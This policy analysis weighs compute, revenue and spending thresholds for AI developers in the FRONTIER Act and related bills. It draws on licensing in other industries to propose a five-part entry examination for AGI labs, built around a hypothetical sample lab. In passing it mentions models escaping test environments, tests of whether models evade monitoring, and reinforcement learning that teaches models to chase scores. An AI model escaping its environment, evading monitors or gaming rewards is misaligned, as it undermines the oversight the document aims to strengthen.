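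A company's revenue and spending figures include those of its affiliates, and the test applies again on the first day of each month. AI spending means money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, regardless of how the company accounts for it.

The sample lab can't reach the large tier by spending alone. If it spends its $2 billion evenly over three years, it passes the $1 billion mark after 18 months. But a large developer must meet both financial conditions, and the lab has no revenue, so it wouldn't qualify even if it had raised and spent $20 billion. The nearest real case is SSI, which plans no product before superintelligence.

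The Canary Institute named this gap the "Ilya loophole", after SSI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, when it appeared in the bill's predecessor, a June discussion draft. The draft put binding duties on companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies the draft would cover. The institute considers the loophole fixed in the July bill, because the lowest tier has no revenue condition and the spending test covers labs with modest revenue.

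SSI would enter the lowest tier if it trained above 10^26 operations. But developers in that tier have to produce a transparency report only when they deploy a model, so a lab that deploys nothing would have to report critical incidents and little else. The spending test matters only once revenue passes $50 million, so it would not affect a lab with no revenue.

The bill doesn't define gross revenue, and this could put the sample lab in the large tier. If the lab earned 4% interest on its shrinking bank balance, it would collect about $120 million over the three years. Accountants don't normally count interest as a technology company's revenue, but a regulator who did would put the lab in that tier. A lab's legal duties shouldn't depend on how a regulator treats interest, and a one-line definition would settle the question.

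The sponsors use tiers to spare small companies. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes a co-sponsor, Scott Franklin, who said that tying coverage to large research investments would let smaller innovators build new technologies instead of dealing with red tape. This is a good argument for the spending condition but not for the revenue condition, because a lab that has spent $1 billion on AI isn't the small innovator he described, whether or not it has customers. Nor is revenue needed to show that a company can afford to comply, since a lab with $2 billion in the bank can afford an auditor.

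If "both" were changed to "either" in the definition of a large developer, the definition would cover the sample lab after 18 months. It would also cover companies with more than $50 million in revenue and less than $1 billion in AI spending, but only if they train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Renting chips for such a run costs at least $56 million at $2 per chip per hour, so the change would affect few ordinary businesses.

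For a lab that does find customers, the monthly test applies sooner than the state laws do. Suppose the sample lab's new model earns $50 million a month from January 2028, and the bill has been law for over a year. The lab's revenue exceeds $50 million during February, so it becomes large on March 1 and has to register by May 30. In New York and Illinois, the same lab would not count as large until January 2029. But both dates come after the lab has trained and released the model, which is too late for an examiner who wants to see the lab beforehand.

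Past spending has the same weakness as revenue, but planned spending does not. An examiner could ask a lab that has raised $2 billion for its budget. A spending trigger alone would catch carmakers with large self-driving programmes and banks that build fraud detectors, so the bill also requires a general-purpose model. The trigger would miss projects that spend little because they start from an open-weight model or use donated or university-owned chips. It works well on labs that rent chips. Reflection AI's lease alone, at $150 million a month, passes $1 billion in seven months.

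The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July, would cover systems that cost over $100 million to train at US cloud prices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). For an operator that offers such a system to others to be covered, it must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. At $2 per chip per hour, $100 million buys 1.8×10^26 operations. The sample lab's second run, of 2×10^26 operations, would cost $111 million and exceed the training threshold, but the bill would not cover the lab because it has earned nothing. Every new system from an established lab would also be exempt at first, because it would have no revenue from the previous year. An unreleased model, such as the one involved in the Hugging Face breach, would be exempt too.

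### Thresholds that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. At least every two years, the official would have to decide whether an increase is warranted. In setting the thresholds, the official would have to consider advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. Such advances will mostly be reasons to lower the compute threshold, which the bill doesn't allow.

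If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as estimated earlier, the threshold would have to fall to 2.8×10^24 operations within two years to still cover models as capable as those that need 10^26 now. Even an official with the power to lower it would struggle to keep up, because changes take effect at least 180 days after publication, and in that time the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of about 2.4.

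If the threshold can only be raised, developers can plan without the risk of a sudden drop. Congress also may not want an appointee to extend federal oversight to small companies without a vote. And if danger comes only from the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as the leaders use more compute. But if a given level of ability is dangerous whoever has it, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less compute to reach. The Canary Institute takes the second view, and plans to ask the sponsors for a threshold that can be lowered and for registration in the lowest tier.

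The bill has since changed, though apparently not on this point. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on November 19. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the revised bill would leave more protective state laws in force, whereas the July text would have barred states from imposing new duties in three areas. On December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the revised bill with two newer proposals. Neither article mentions a change to the tiers or to the rule on increases. The first things to check in the new text are the word "both" in the definition of a large developer and the word "increase" in the official's powers.

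### What Anthropic's figures mean for compute thresholds

Compute thresholds assume that the most capable models use the most compute, but Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave a strong reason to doubt this on December 4, 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Many used far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the statement.

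Anthropic would still be covered because its other models presumably used more compute, and under the July text one such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. Its revenue and spending would then put it in the top tier, but that status would depend on a few models. A rival with the same revenue and spending that kept every training run at 9×10^25 operations would not be in any tier.

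The gap is wider for individual models. The bill requires transparency reports only for frontier models, and a large developer's safety framework has to cover only those models, so most of the year's Claude models would need neither. California, New York and Illinois use the same figure. The companies may well cover these models voluntarily.

On these figures, the sample lab could get close to the frontier without becoming a frontier developer. Its first run uses 5×10^25 operations, half the threshold. With a sixfold improvement in efficiency, that run can do what would have taken 3×10^26 operations a year earlier. A founder who has just left a leading company may know many of the methods needed for that improvement.

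Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the training compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Such estimates are rough. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos model, cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that training Mythos took around 10^27 operations, which he based on Anthropic's overall supply of computing power. Greenblatt may be right, since Kaplan was describing most models, not all. But a regulator who needs to know whether a model exceeds a compute threshold will need records from the developer or the owner of the chips.

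The FRONTIER Act's wording also leaves unclear when a lab becomes a frontier developer. The Act defines a frontier developer as one that "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model, and a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. When the sample lab starts its second run on May 1, no model meets that definition yet. The lab might become a frontier developer that day, because it has initiated the training, or on August 25, when the total passes 10^26 operations. The Canary Institute reads the Act as setting the later date. California avoids this ambiguity by covering developers that intend to pass the threshold, and a federal entry test would need similar wording.

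Some labs pass the threshold without building anything powerful. A lab with outdated methods could use 2×10^26 operations to train a mediocre model. Flagging that lab would be a false alarm under a rule about dangerous models, but a test of competence might reasonably cover it, since wasting $111 million may suggest incompetence.

### Measuring what a model can do

If compute is an unreliable sign of a model's ability, a law could use ability itself to decide which projects the test covers. But nobody can measure the ability of a model that doesn't exist yet, so a trigger based on ability normally works only after training.

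OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recently proposed using pretraining loss, which is available somewhat earlier. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Pachocki wants developers to compare their losses and use them to set shared safety standards. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR staff member, speaking personally, who thought this measure much better than compute alone because so much progress comes from efficiency. A lab that finds a more efficient training method gets a lower loss with the same compute.

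Kaplan's reply shows what the measure leaves out. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems and completing tasks, and this can raise its ability a great deal without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan set the losses of four OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
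|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that applied below a loss of 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan added that a limit on pretraining loss might push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. A practical objection in the blog post is that losses depend on the test data and on how each company splits text into pieces, so figures from different companies may be hard to compare.

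Kaplan prefers to measure finished models, along with other checks such as testing directly whether a model can evade monitoring. The public version of the capability index, which combines many test results into one score, comes from the research group Epoch AI. The scores are informative but imprecise. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.63, with a 90% confidence interval from 142.62 to 147.29. The best models have been gaining about 14 points a year, so that interval spans about four months of progress. If a law set its threshold at 145, the developer and the regulator could use the same data to argue opposite sides of whether the model had crossed it. A capability trigger also misses any model that its developer never lets outsiders test, and it may catch a model whose developer trained it to do well on the tests.

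A lab that starts from somebody else's open-weight model, though, can look up that model's capability score before it starts work. An entry test could apply to anyone who plans to modify a model above a certain score and has more than a trivial amount of compute to do it. This rule would cover projects that compute and spending thresholds miss. But it would also cover many students and small businesses that only want a better chatbot, and finding them would be hard.

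### Regulating the company instead of the model

Entity-based regulation applies to companies based on their characteristics, usually size or spending, and covers everything they do with AI. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment published an argument for regulating frontier AI this way. An entry test must be entity-based to some extent, because at the start of a project there is an organisation to examine but no model yet.

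Many failures also come from the organisation rather than a particular model. The staff on call at OpenAI who let an evaluation continue after an alert would have faced the same decision whichever model had triggered it. A company's security, staffing and safety team's authority affect all its models. A company-wide rule also covers models used only internally, and it avoids disputes over whether a fine-tuned version is a new model. Under such a rule, developers gain nothing by keeping each training run just under a threshold.

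The FRONTIER Act is only partly entity-based. Its upper tiers depend on a company's finances, but they apply only to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. If efficient methods bring new models below that figure, new companies will escape the upper tiers however large they grow. A purely entity-based law would drop the compute condition and rely on spending. It would then have to define relevant spending, or it would also cover carmakers.

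A law requiring a test would also have to define what counts as one company. The July text defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a parent that owns a lab directly. That is probably a drafting slip, since laws of this kind normally cover both direct and indirect control, but a well-funded subsidiary would have good reason to argue for the literal reading.

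The main weakness of entity-based rules is that they use a developer's size as a proxy for danger. They make sense if the first AGI is likely to come from one of the few richest companies. They are much less useful against a 20-person team that improves a downloaded model, and a spending threshold low enough to cover that team would also cover thousands of harmless firms.

Despite Kaplan's figures, compute can still be useful as a first filter, which can tolerate errors that a final decision can't. A lab can roughly estimate a run's compute before it starts by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. The datacentre's owner can check the figure against its bills. The calculation doesn't depend on what the founders say about AGI, and it rules out almost everyone without an interview. No other trigger has all of these advantages. If the filter catches a lab by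 mistake, an examiner can release it at the next stage after looking at its plans.

The filter needs a threshold lower than 10^26. Renting the computers for a run at 10^25, the EU's threshold, costs about $5.6 million, which is still far more than most university groups can afford. That threshold would also cover both of the sample lab's runs.

A law could also count all the compute a company uses in a year instead of the compute behind each model. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The sample lab's chips can perform about 3.2×10^26 operations a year, so the lab would exceed a threshold of 10^26 even if it split the work among a dozen small models. The count would include failed experiments and reinforcement learning. It would have to exclude the compute companies use to answer customers' questions, or the law would also cover businesses that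 only run other people's models.

Together, these points favour a sequence of triggers over a single one. Planned compute would determine who has to give notice, and planned spending, regardless of revenue, would then determine which of them sit the examination. A separate rule would have to cover people who modify very capable open-weight models, and it would be the hardest of the three to write.

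### Four projects under every trigger

The sample lab says openly that it is building AGI. An invented university group has 15 researchers, a $5 million grant, 200 borrowed chips and "AGI" in the name of its programme. The open-source collective, also invented, consists of volunteers who use $560,000 in donations and 10^24 operations to improve one of the best open-weight models, which they call a free assistant. The leading lab earns and spends enough to fall in the top federal tier, has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations and says it wants to build AGI.

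| Trigger | Sample lab | University group | Open-source collective | Leading lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A run above 10^26 operations | Second run only | No | No, counting only its own compute | Yes, though perhaps not for most of its models |
| A run above 10^25 operations | Both runs | No | No, counting only its own compute | Yes |
| Over 10^26 operations a year across the company | Yes | No | No | Yes |
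| $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Yes, after 18 months; at once if planned spending counts | No | No | Yes |
| Over $50 million in revenue over 36 months | No | No | No | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Lowest tier, from the second run | No tier | Probably no tier | Top tier |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No, for lack of revenue | No | No | Yes, for products that have earned enough |
| Valuation above $1 billion | Yes | Has none | Has none | Yes |
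| Measured capability near the best released models | Unknown before training | Probably not | Yes, from the day of the download | Yes |
| Declared aim of building AGI | Yes, until its lawyers object | Yes | No | Yes |

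## Deciding what to examine and who examines it

Before the sample lab trains anything, an examiner can assess only its 40 people, its bank balance and its plan. Regulators in other industries have the same problem with newcomers, since nobody can inspect a reactor before it exists, but they have had decades to work out what to ask instead.

### What newcomers must show in other industries

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ask applicants for a reactor licence about their technical qualifications, finances and character. The NRC's long-standing rules require a company to show that it has, or can get, the money for construction and fuel, and later that it can cover five years of operating costs and the reactor's eventual dismantling. Everyone who works the controls also needs their own licence, which lasts six years and requires a written exam and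 a practical test.

The process is slow. The NRC took almost four years, from March 2008 to February 2012, to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. It took 22 months to turn down Oklo, a California startup with a new type of small reactor, in January 2022. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The NRC rejected Oklo's application because it didn't explain well enough what accidents could happen or which parts of the design would prevent them. Oklo had to show that its reactor was safe, so the NRC did not have to prove that it was dangerous. An AI authority would also need to put the burden of proof on the applicant, since it could rarely prove that a lab with no model was dangerous.

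To get a national bank charter, founders must satisfy the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency that they understand banking law, have competent managers and enough capital, and can expect to make a profit. The office aims to decide within 120 days. Its first approval lets the founders organise the bank but not open it. They normally have a year to raise the capital and 18 months to open, and examiners visit before the bank opens. The office can therefore assess the people first and the premises once they exist. An AI law could copy this by letting a lab hire staff and rent chips after a first approval, and start training after a second.

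Britain also tests the people who run its banks. A regulator must approve a chief executive or head of risk as "fit and proper", a test that covers honesty, competence and personal finances. Each senior manager has a written list of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas and the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it, the regulator can penalise the manager personally.

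American stockbroking firms must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body that the industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. FINRA interviews applicants and checks their business plans, capital, record-keeping and systems for supervising staff. Supervisors need at least a year's direct experience of what they will supervise, or two years of related experience. If an applicant or its people have certain disciplinary records, FINRA presumes that it should reject the application.

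People who work with the most dangerous pathogens face the strictest personal checks. A laboratory that wants to keep the anthrax bacterium or the Ebola virus must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access to the pathogen. The laboratory must also submit plans for biosafety, security and emergencies, rehearse them every year, and name a responsible official with authority to act for the whole institution.

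| Field | What the organisation must show | Who needs personal clearance | Time limits and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | Technical skill, money, a safe design | Reactor operators | Almost four years for Vogtle; refusal after 22 months for Oklo; an 18-month target since 2025 |
| US national banks | Capable managers, capital, a credible business plan | Directors and senior managers, as part of the application | 120-day target, then up to 18 months to open |
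| Brokers (FINRA) | Capital, supervision, records, experienced supervisors | Brokers and supervisors, by examination | FINRA has 180 days |
| Dangerous pathogens | Biosafety, security and emergency plans | Everyone with access | Registration lasts at most three years |

Organisations that pass these tests still make serious mistakes. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention helps run the pathogen programme, and in 2014 it may have exposed dozens of its staff to anthrax bacteria that one of its laboratories had failed to kill. A year later, the US Army found that its laboratory at Dugway in Utah had been shipping live anthrax as dead samples for about a decade. Both institutions were considered competent, but they trusted a safety step without checking that it had worked, much as OpenAI and Anthropic trusted that their test environments had no internet access.

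### The plan for an AI watchdog modelled on FINRA

In July 2026, Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that the Trump administration was considering an independent AI regulator similar to FINRA. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. The regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI companies had complained that the government's actions in June were improvised, and the plan would give them more certainty and a role in setting the standards.

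Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had published a similar proposal three days earlier. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States. Altman, Musk and Nadella praised the idea.

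Both proposals borrowed FINRA's structure but left out its entry test. FINRA examines firms before they do any business, whereas the AI watchdog would have examined finished models. The sample lab could have hired any staff, trained any model and used it in-house without an examination.

The Council on Foreign Relations article argued that a FINRA-style body could work but listed several unsolved problems, most of which would also affect an entry test. A regulator funded by the industry has a reason to go easy on it, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA partly addresses this by having more public governors than industry ones on its board. An AI examiner would also collect secrets from every leading lab, making it one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. A certificate for a model goes out of date when the developer changes the model. This is less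 of a problem for an entry test, because a company's staff and security usually change more slowly than its models, but a pass would still need renewal.

Officials circulated a draft executive order for the plan inside the administration, but it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). Two weeks later, he signed the voluntary accord with the companies. Musk described that arrangement as "grading each other's homework", which he considered better than companies grading only their own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

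PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that the accord lets each company choose its own auditor and doesn't require anyone to publish the results. On December 3, six companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for settling the standards.

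### What entry tests do to quality, prices and numbers

Most research on entry tests concerns ordinary trades, and it is not encouraging. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) compares occupations that some states license and others don't. Licensing an entire occupation raised wages by about 15% and reduced the number of people working in it by about 29%. Customers valued the licence enough to offset about 80% of the higher prices they paid, but workers and customers together still lost about 12% of what the occupation had been worth to them.

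*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) studied a website where people hire tradesmen for home repairs. Stricter licensing was associated with fewer competitors and higher prices, but customers gave no better ratings and were no more likely to come back. *Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?* (Angrist and Guryan, 2008) found that American states with compulsory tests paid teachers more without attracting better-educated ones.

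Licensing has done more good in work where incompetence can kill. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compares American states and cities with and without midwife licensing, which they introduced at different times between 1900 and 1940. Licensing reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. This is better evidence for an AI entry test than any from home repairs, but a 7% reduction gives little reason to expect that a test would make AGI safe.

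*Regulations, Market Structure, Institutions, and the Cost of Financial Intermediation* (Demirgüç-Kunt, Laeven and Levine, 2004) used data on more than 1,400 banks in 72 countries. In countries that rejected a larger share of applications for new banks, existing banks kept a wider gap between the interest they charged and the interest they paid. Established AI companies would also gain from limits on new competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting AI companies use safety to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

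Easy entry can make existing firms less safe, however. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, examined a nineteenth-century American rule that required the founders of a national bank to have $50,000 of capital in a town of up to 6,000 people and $100,000 in a somewhat larger one. When a census put a town just over 6,000, the requirement doubled for new banks but not for existing ones. Where entry was cheaper, banks lent more and local business grew, but banks also took more risks and failed more often. That supports the claim that rivals push careful organisations to cut safety. But the barrier was money, so the study can't show whether examiners can pick out safe applicants.

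It is also hard to tell how many newcomers a test keeps out. Founders opened more than 100 new US banks a year between 1990 and 2008, but only seven in total from 2009 to 2013. Many bankers blamed the stricter regulation that followed the financial crisis. Adams and Gramlich (2016), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, estimated that at least three quarters of the decline would have happened anyway, because low interest rates and a weak economy made new banks unattractive.

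None of these studies could have measured an effect on rare disasters. The midwife study could detect an effect because childbirth was dangerous, with more than 600 deaths for every 100,000 births in much of the period. Suppose an AI entry test halved each project's yearly chance of a disaster, from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 2,300 project-years with the test and as many without it. With 36 projects in each group, the study would take 64 years, and the unexamined projects would have about 46 disasters in that time.

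An authority would have to judge its test by smaller events, such as thefts, escapes from test environments and alerts that staff ignored. These events are useful evidence only if the test improves the same habits that prevent disasters, which seems likely for security but much less certain for control of an AGI. The costs of licensing trades such as plumbing apply more readily to AGI, since a test will probably reduce the number of entrants and strengthen the companies that have already passed. Having fewer plumbers is a loss, but whether having fewer AGI projects would be one depends on how much danger each project adds.

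### A draft test with five criteria

An examiner could score a lab from 0 to 2 on each of five criteria. A 0 means the lab has nothing an outsider can check, a 1 means it has part of what it needs, and a 2 means it has shown that its arrangements work. To pass, a lab should need at least 1 on every criterion and 2 on the two that a drill can settle, security and the power to halt work. Averaging the scores would let a rich lab make up for poor security with a large safety budget.

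The examination starts with the lab's staff, because everything else depends on having qualified people. The lab names those responsible for training, security and safety testing, and provides their references and a list of the incidents they have handled. Each of them then takes a practical test. The Foundation for American Innovation and other supporters of outside verification rely on specialists to make this kind of judgment. These specialists can draw on some experience from MATS, a fellowship for AI safety researchers, which asked applicants in 2026 to assess a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that about 394 of some 600 eligible applicants took the test. Graders used four levels, from "exceeds expectations" to "below expectations", and a separate label, "Cheated", for applicants who had misused AI tools.

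A lab can pretend to meet this criterion by listing a famous adviser who visits twice a year, or by hiring someone just to sit the examination and then leave. Payroll and code records show who does the work. If a named person leaves, the lab should have to report it and put forward a replacement. To catch AI-written answers, the examiner can question candidates in person about their own lab's plan.

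The number of staff matters as well as their quality. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person awake at the monitors at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and at least five once they take holidays. A reactor control room must always have a licensed operator at the controls, and a lab whose agents run overnight needs similar coverage. Five people are an eighth of the sample lab's staff.

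The security of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is easier to test because the examiner doesn't need a real model. The examiner can put a dummy file of the same size on the lab's machines and hire a team to steal it. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which a thief could copy in 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the lab limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, the same theft takes more than 18 days, which gives the staff time to notice.

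The usual way to fake security is to show a genuine certificate for the wrong thing, such as the office laptops when the model will be in a rented datacentre. The examiner can check this on the certificate's first page, which normally lists what the inspectors looked at. A lab could also tighten its security for an announced test and relax it afterwards, so the attempted theft should be unannounced. The examiner should compare active accounts with the payroll, because former employees often keep their access.

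The law would have to say which thieves the lab must keep out. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, describes five security levels, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable governments. If the law required the highest level, every applicant would probably fail.

The safety plan needs stopping conditions that leave little room for argument. For example, it might require the engineer on call to stop all tests within 15 minutes if a model gets out of a test environment, and allow only the head of safety to restart them. A promise to pause "if risks become unacceptable" leaves open what triggers the pause, how quickly it must happen and who is responsible. A language model can write 40 pages of such promises in a few minutes, so they are weak evidence of competence.

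An examiner can expose an empty plan by describing an alert to several people who would be on call and asking each separately what they would do. The alert could be a disguised version of the one OpenAI's staff decided not to act on in June 2026. If the answers differ from each other or from the plan, the staff don't really have a plan. The lab should also deposit a dated copy of the plan with the authority, so that it can't quietly weaken the conditions once a model gets close to meeting them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act is milder, requiring a large developer that significantly changes its safety framework to publish its reasons within 30 days.

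The money a lab reserves for safety should include enough to cover a pause in its work. If the sample lab stopped work for 90 days, its 10,000 chips would cost $43 million in rent, and its 40 staff would cost about $10 million more, assuming $1 million each per year. That is less than 3% of the $2 billion it has raised, so it could afford the pause in its first year. In its third year, with most of the money gone, it might not be able to. The lab should put the money for a pause in trust at the start, as reactor owners do with money for dismantling.

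Safety budgets are easy to inflate, because a company can relabel ordinary work. A filter that stops a chatbot from swearing may count as safety in the accounts. A company can also fail to deliver the computing power it promised. In July 2023, OpenAI said that a team working on the control of superintelligence would get 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never got close to that much and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests. An examiner should read the computing logs, which record who used the chips, together with the safety team's refused requests.

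Finally, one named person must be able to halt work at any hour, with a deputy for when that person is asleep. The examiner needs to see a document granting this authority, a contract under which only the board can dismiss the person, and a drill. Halting the sample lab's chips for two hours wastes $40,000 of rent, and training can resume from the last saved copy of the model, so cost is a weak reason to refuse the drill.

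A developer can fake this criterion by appointing a head of safety who has no access to the controls or whose bonus depends on the release date. Examiners can detect the first problem by running a drill on a Saturday night and the second by reading the employment contract. After a year or two, they can also check the record of actual halts. If there have been none, either nothing has gone wrong or nobody dares to use the power, and interviews with junior staff will usually show which.

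### How the sample lab would score

Suppose 33 of the sample lab's 40 staff build the model, three work on safety, one works on security and three run the office. An examination produces these results:

| Criterion | What the examiner finds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified staff | Excellent engineers; two of the three safety staff have run tests at a leading lab; nobody covers nights | 1 |
| Security | The dummy file left the datacentre on a Saturday, and nobody noticed until Monday | 0 |
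| Safety plan | Clear thresholds for biological weapons and hacking, but no deadlines for acting on them | 1 |
| Reserved money | The board has voted for $60 million but could take it back | 1 |
| Power to halt | The chief executive stopped the chips in nine minutes on a weekday; on a Saturday night it took seven hours to reach him, and he has no deputy | 1 |

The lab scores 4 out of 10 and fails, mainly on security. It could put the money in trust within days and appoint a deputy within weeks. Security would take longer, perhaps six months, because the lab has to find the people. Ten more staff at $1 million a year each would cost 0.5% of what it has raised.

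The delay would set the lab's model back by less time than it seems. The first run was due to start on February 1, 2027 and take 58 days. If training becomes six times as efficient each year and the lab learns of the improvements, the same result would need only about 2×10^25 operations by August, which would take 24 days. The lab would have its model in late August instead of at the end of March.

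The five criteria mostly test whether a lab can keep its model from being stolen, notice trouble and stop. Even a perfect score would not show that the lab could control an AGI, because nobody knows how to show that. Critics can fairly say that such a test would give the public false confidence. That is a reason to describe a pass as permission to start rather than a certificate of safety, and to keep examining the lab once it has a model.

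### Who is able to judge

Yudkowsky observed in 2008 that it is hard to rank people whose ability exceeds your own. An examiner who isn't skilled enough to work at the lab may be unable to tell a brilliant safety researcher from a merely confident one. This matters a great deal for the safety plan, because someone has to decide whether its thresholds and methods make sense, but less for the drills, since timing a shutdown takes no expertise.

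Experts often disagree about such questions. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found this in *TASTE*, which tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Baig and colleagues then checked how often the two pairs' preferences matched.

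Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53% of the time on which of two proposals was better, barely more than chance. Afterwards they agreed 49% of the time. Discussion did raise agreement, from 59% to 68%, on judgements in which researchers reported strong confidence, but these were fewer than a fifth of the total.

The study's headline figure for agreement between researchers comes from easier cases. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had judged with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart, and they limited how often any proposal could appear. Other researchers scored the same proposal higher in an estimated 77% of the remaining 92 pairs. Another measure, using only pairs where a second researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered only 50 pairs.

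Agreement is not the same as being right, but a simple model connects them. If one proposal really is better, and each of two judges independently picks it with probability q, they agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

Agreement of 77% then implies that each judge is right about 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% implies about 62%. An authority could use a panel and go with the majority:

| Type of case | One examiner | Three examiners | Nine examiners |
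|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut (77% agreement) | 87% | 95% | Over 99% |
| All cases, before discussion (53% agreement) | 62% | 68% | 78% |

A small panel is enough when one plan is clearly better than another. In difficult cases, even a panel of nine experts would be wrong more than a fifth of the time. The real error rate could be higher, because people who trained in the same places share mistakes, which can look like agreement. However, the study compared research ideas that all came from the same AI model. Real applicants may differ much more, and examiners would need to spot bad plans, which is probably easier than choosing between two decent ones.

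AI models were not ready to replace the panel in August 2026. The best of those tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance. Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when they saw the same two proposals in the opposite order. An AI examiner's strictness can also depend heavily on its instructions. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can recognise weak research plans, the older open-weight model LLaMA-3.3-70B caught only 5% of the plans that experts considered weak. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 56% but also rejected about a quarter of the good ones.

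Human experts are scarce, and most have a conflict of interest. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the labs that build them, and that nearly 70% of people with new doctorates in AI go straight into the private sector. Government also has trouble keeping the experts it hires. The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation left in July after three months, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, said in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (AP, 2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

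### Licensing the verifiers and not the labs

The FRONTIER Act tries to solve the shortage by using private verifiers and testing them. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an organisation that wants to verify the largest developers needs a licence from the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It must submit a plan that covers its measurements and methods, how it will update them, how it will prescribe corrections and check that the developer makes them, which subcontractors it will use, and the technical qualifications of everyone doing the assessments. The Under Secretary may grant the licence only after finding the applicant independent of the AI industry and every part of its plan adequate.

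The verifier can also lose its licence if it misled the official, strayed seriously from its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. The same applies if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

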